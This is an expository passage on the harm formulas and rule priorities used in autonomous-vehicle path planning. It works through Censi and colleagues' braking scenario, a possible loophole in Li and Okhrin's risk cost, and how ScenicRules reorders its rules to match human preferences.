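All of these methods need a formula for harm, and the choice of formula can reverse the decision. Censi and colleagues planned a path for a car driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. At the maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. If the rule measures only impact speed, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If the rule puts avoiding collisions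 that are the car's fault before avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

The second order could be much worse for a cyclist who swerves in front of the car. The car would hit the cyclist rather than an oncoming vehicle, because the cyclist would have caused the first collision and the car would have caused the second. A rule on human injury ranked above both would prevent this if the cyclist would be hurt more badly. Censi and colleagues rank human safety highest in their example.

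Li and Okhrin's formula can also reward added risk to the car's occupants, which a designer who wants to protect people might not expect. Suppose only the car and a cyclist are involved, and the cyclist faces the greater risk. If the occupants' risk rises by 0.01 and nothing else changes, the average risk rises by 0.005 but the difference between the two risks falls by 0.01. Both terms have the same weight, so the total cost falls. In the tests the occupants' risk fell as well, so the agent doesn't seem to have exploited this.

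A reward based on a collision penalty also contains a judgement about harm, usually as one unexplained number. Rules and limits at least make that judgement easier to inspect and change. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities after a public debate. *ScenicRules* (2026) instead adjusts the order of its rules to match human preferences. Its algorithm starts with an expert's ranking, tries swapping each pair of rule groups, and keeps the swap that makes the ranking agree best with people's choices between drives. It repeats this until no swap improves the agreement. A more cautious version swaps only neighbouring groups to preserve most of the expert's order.
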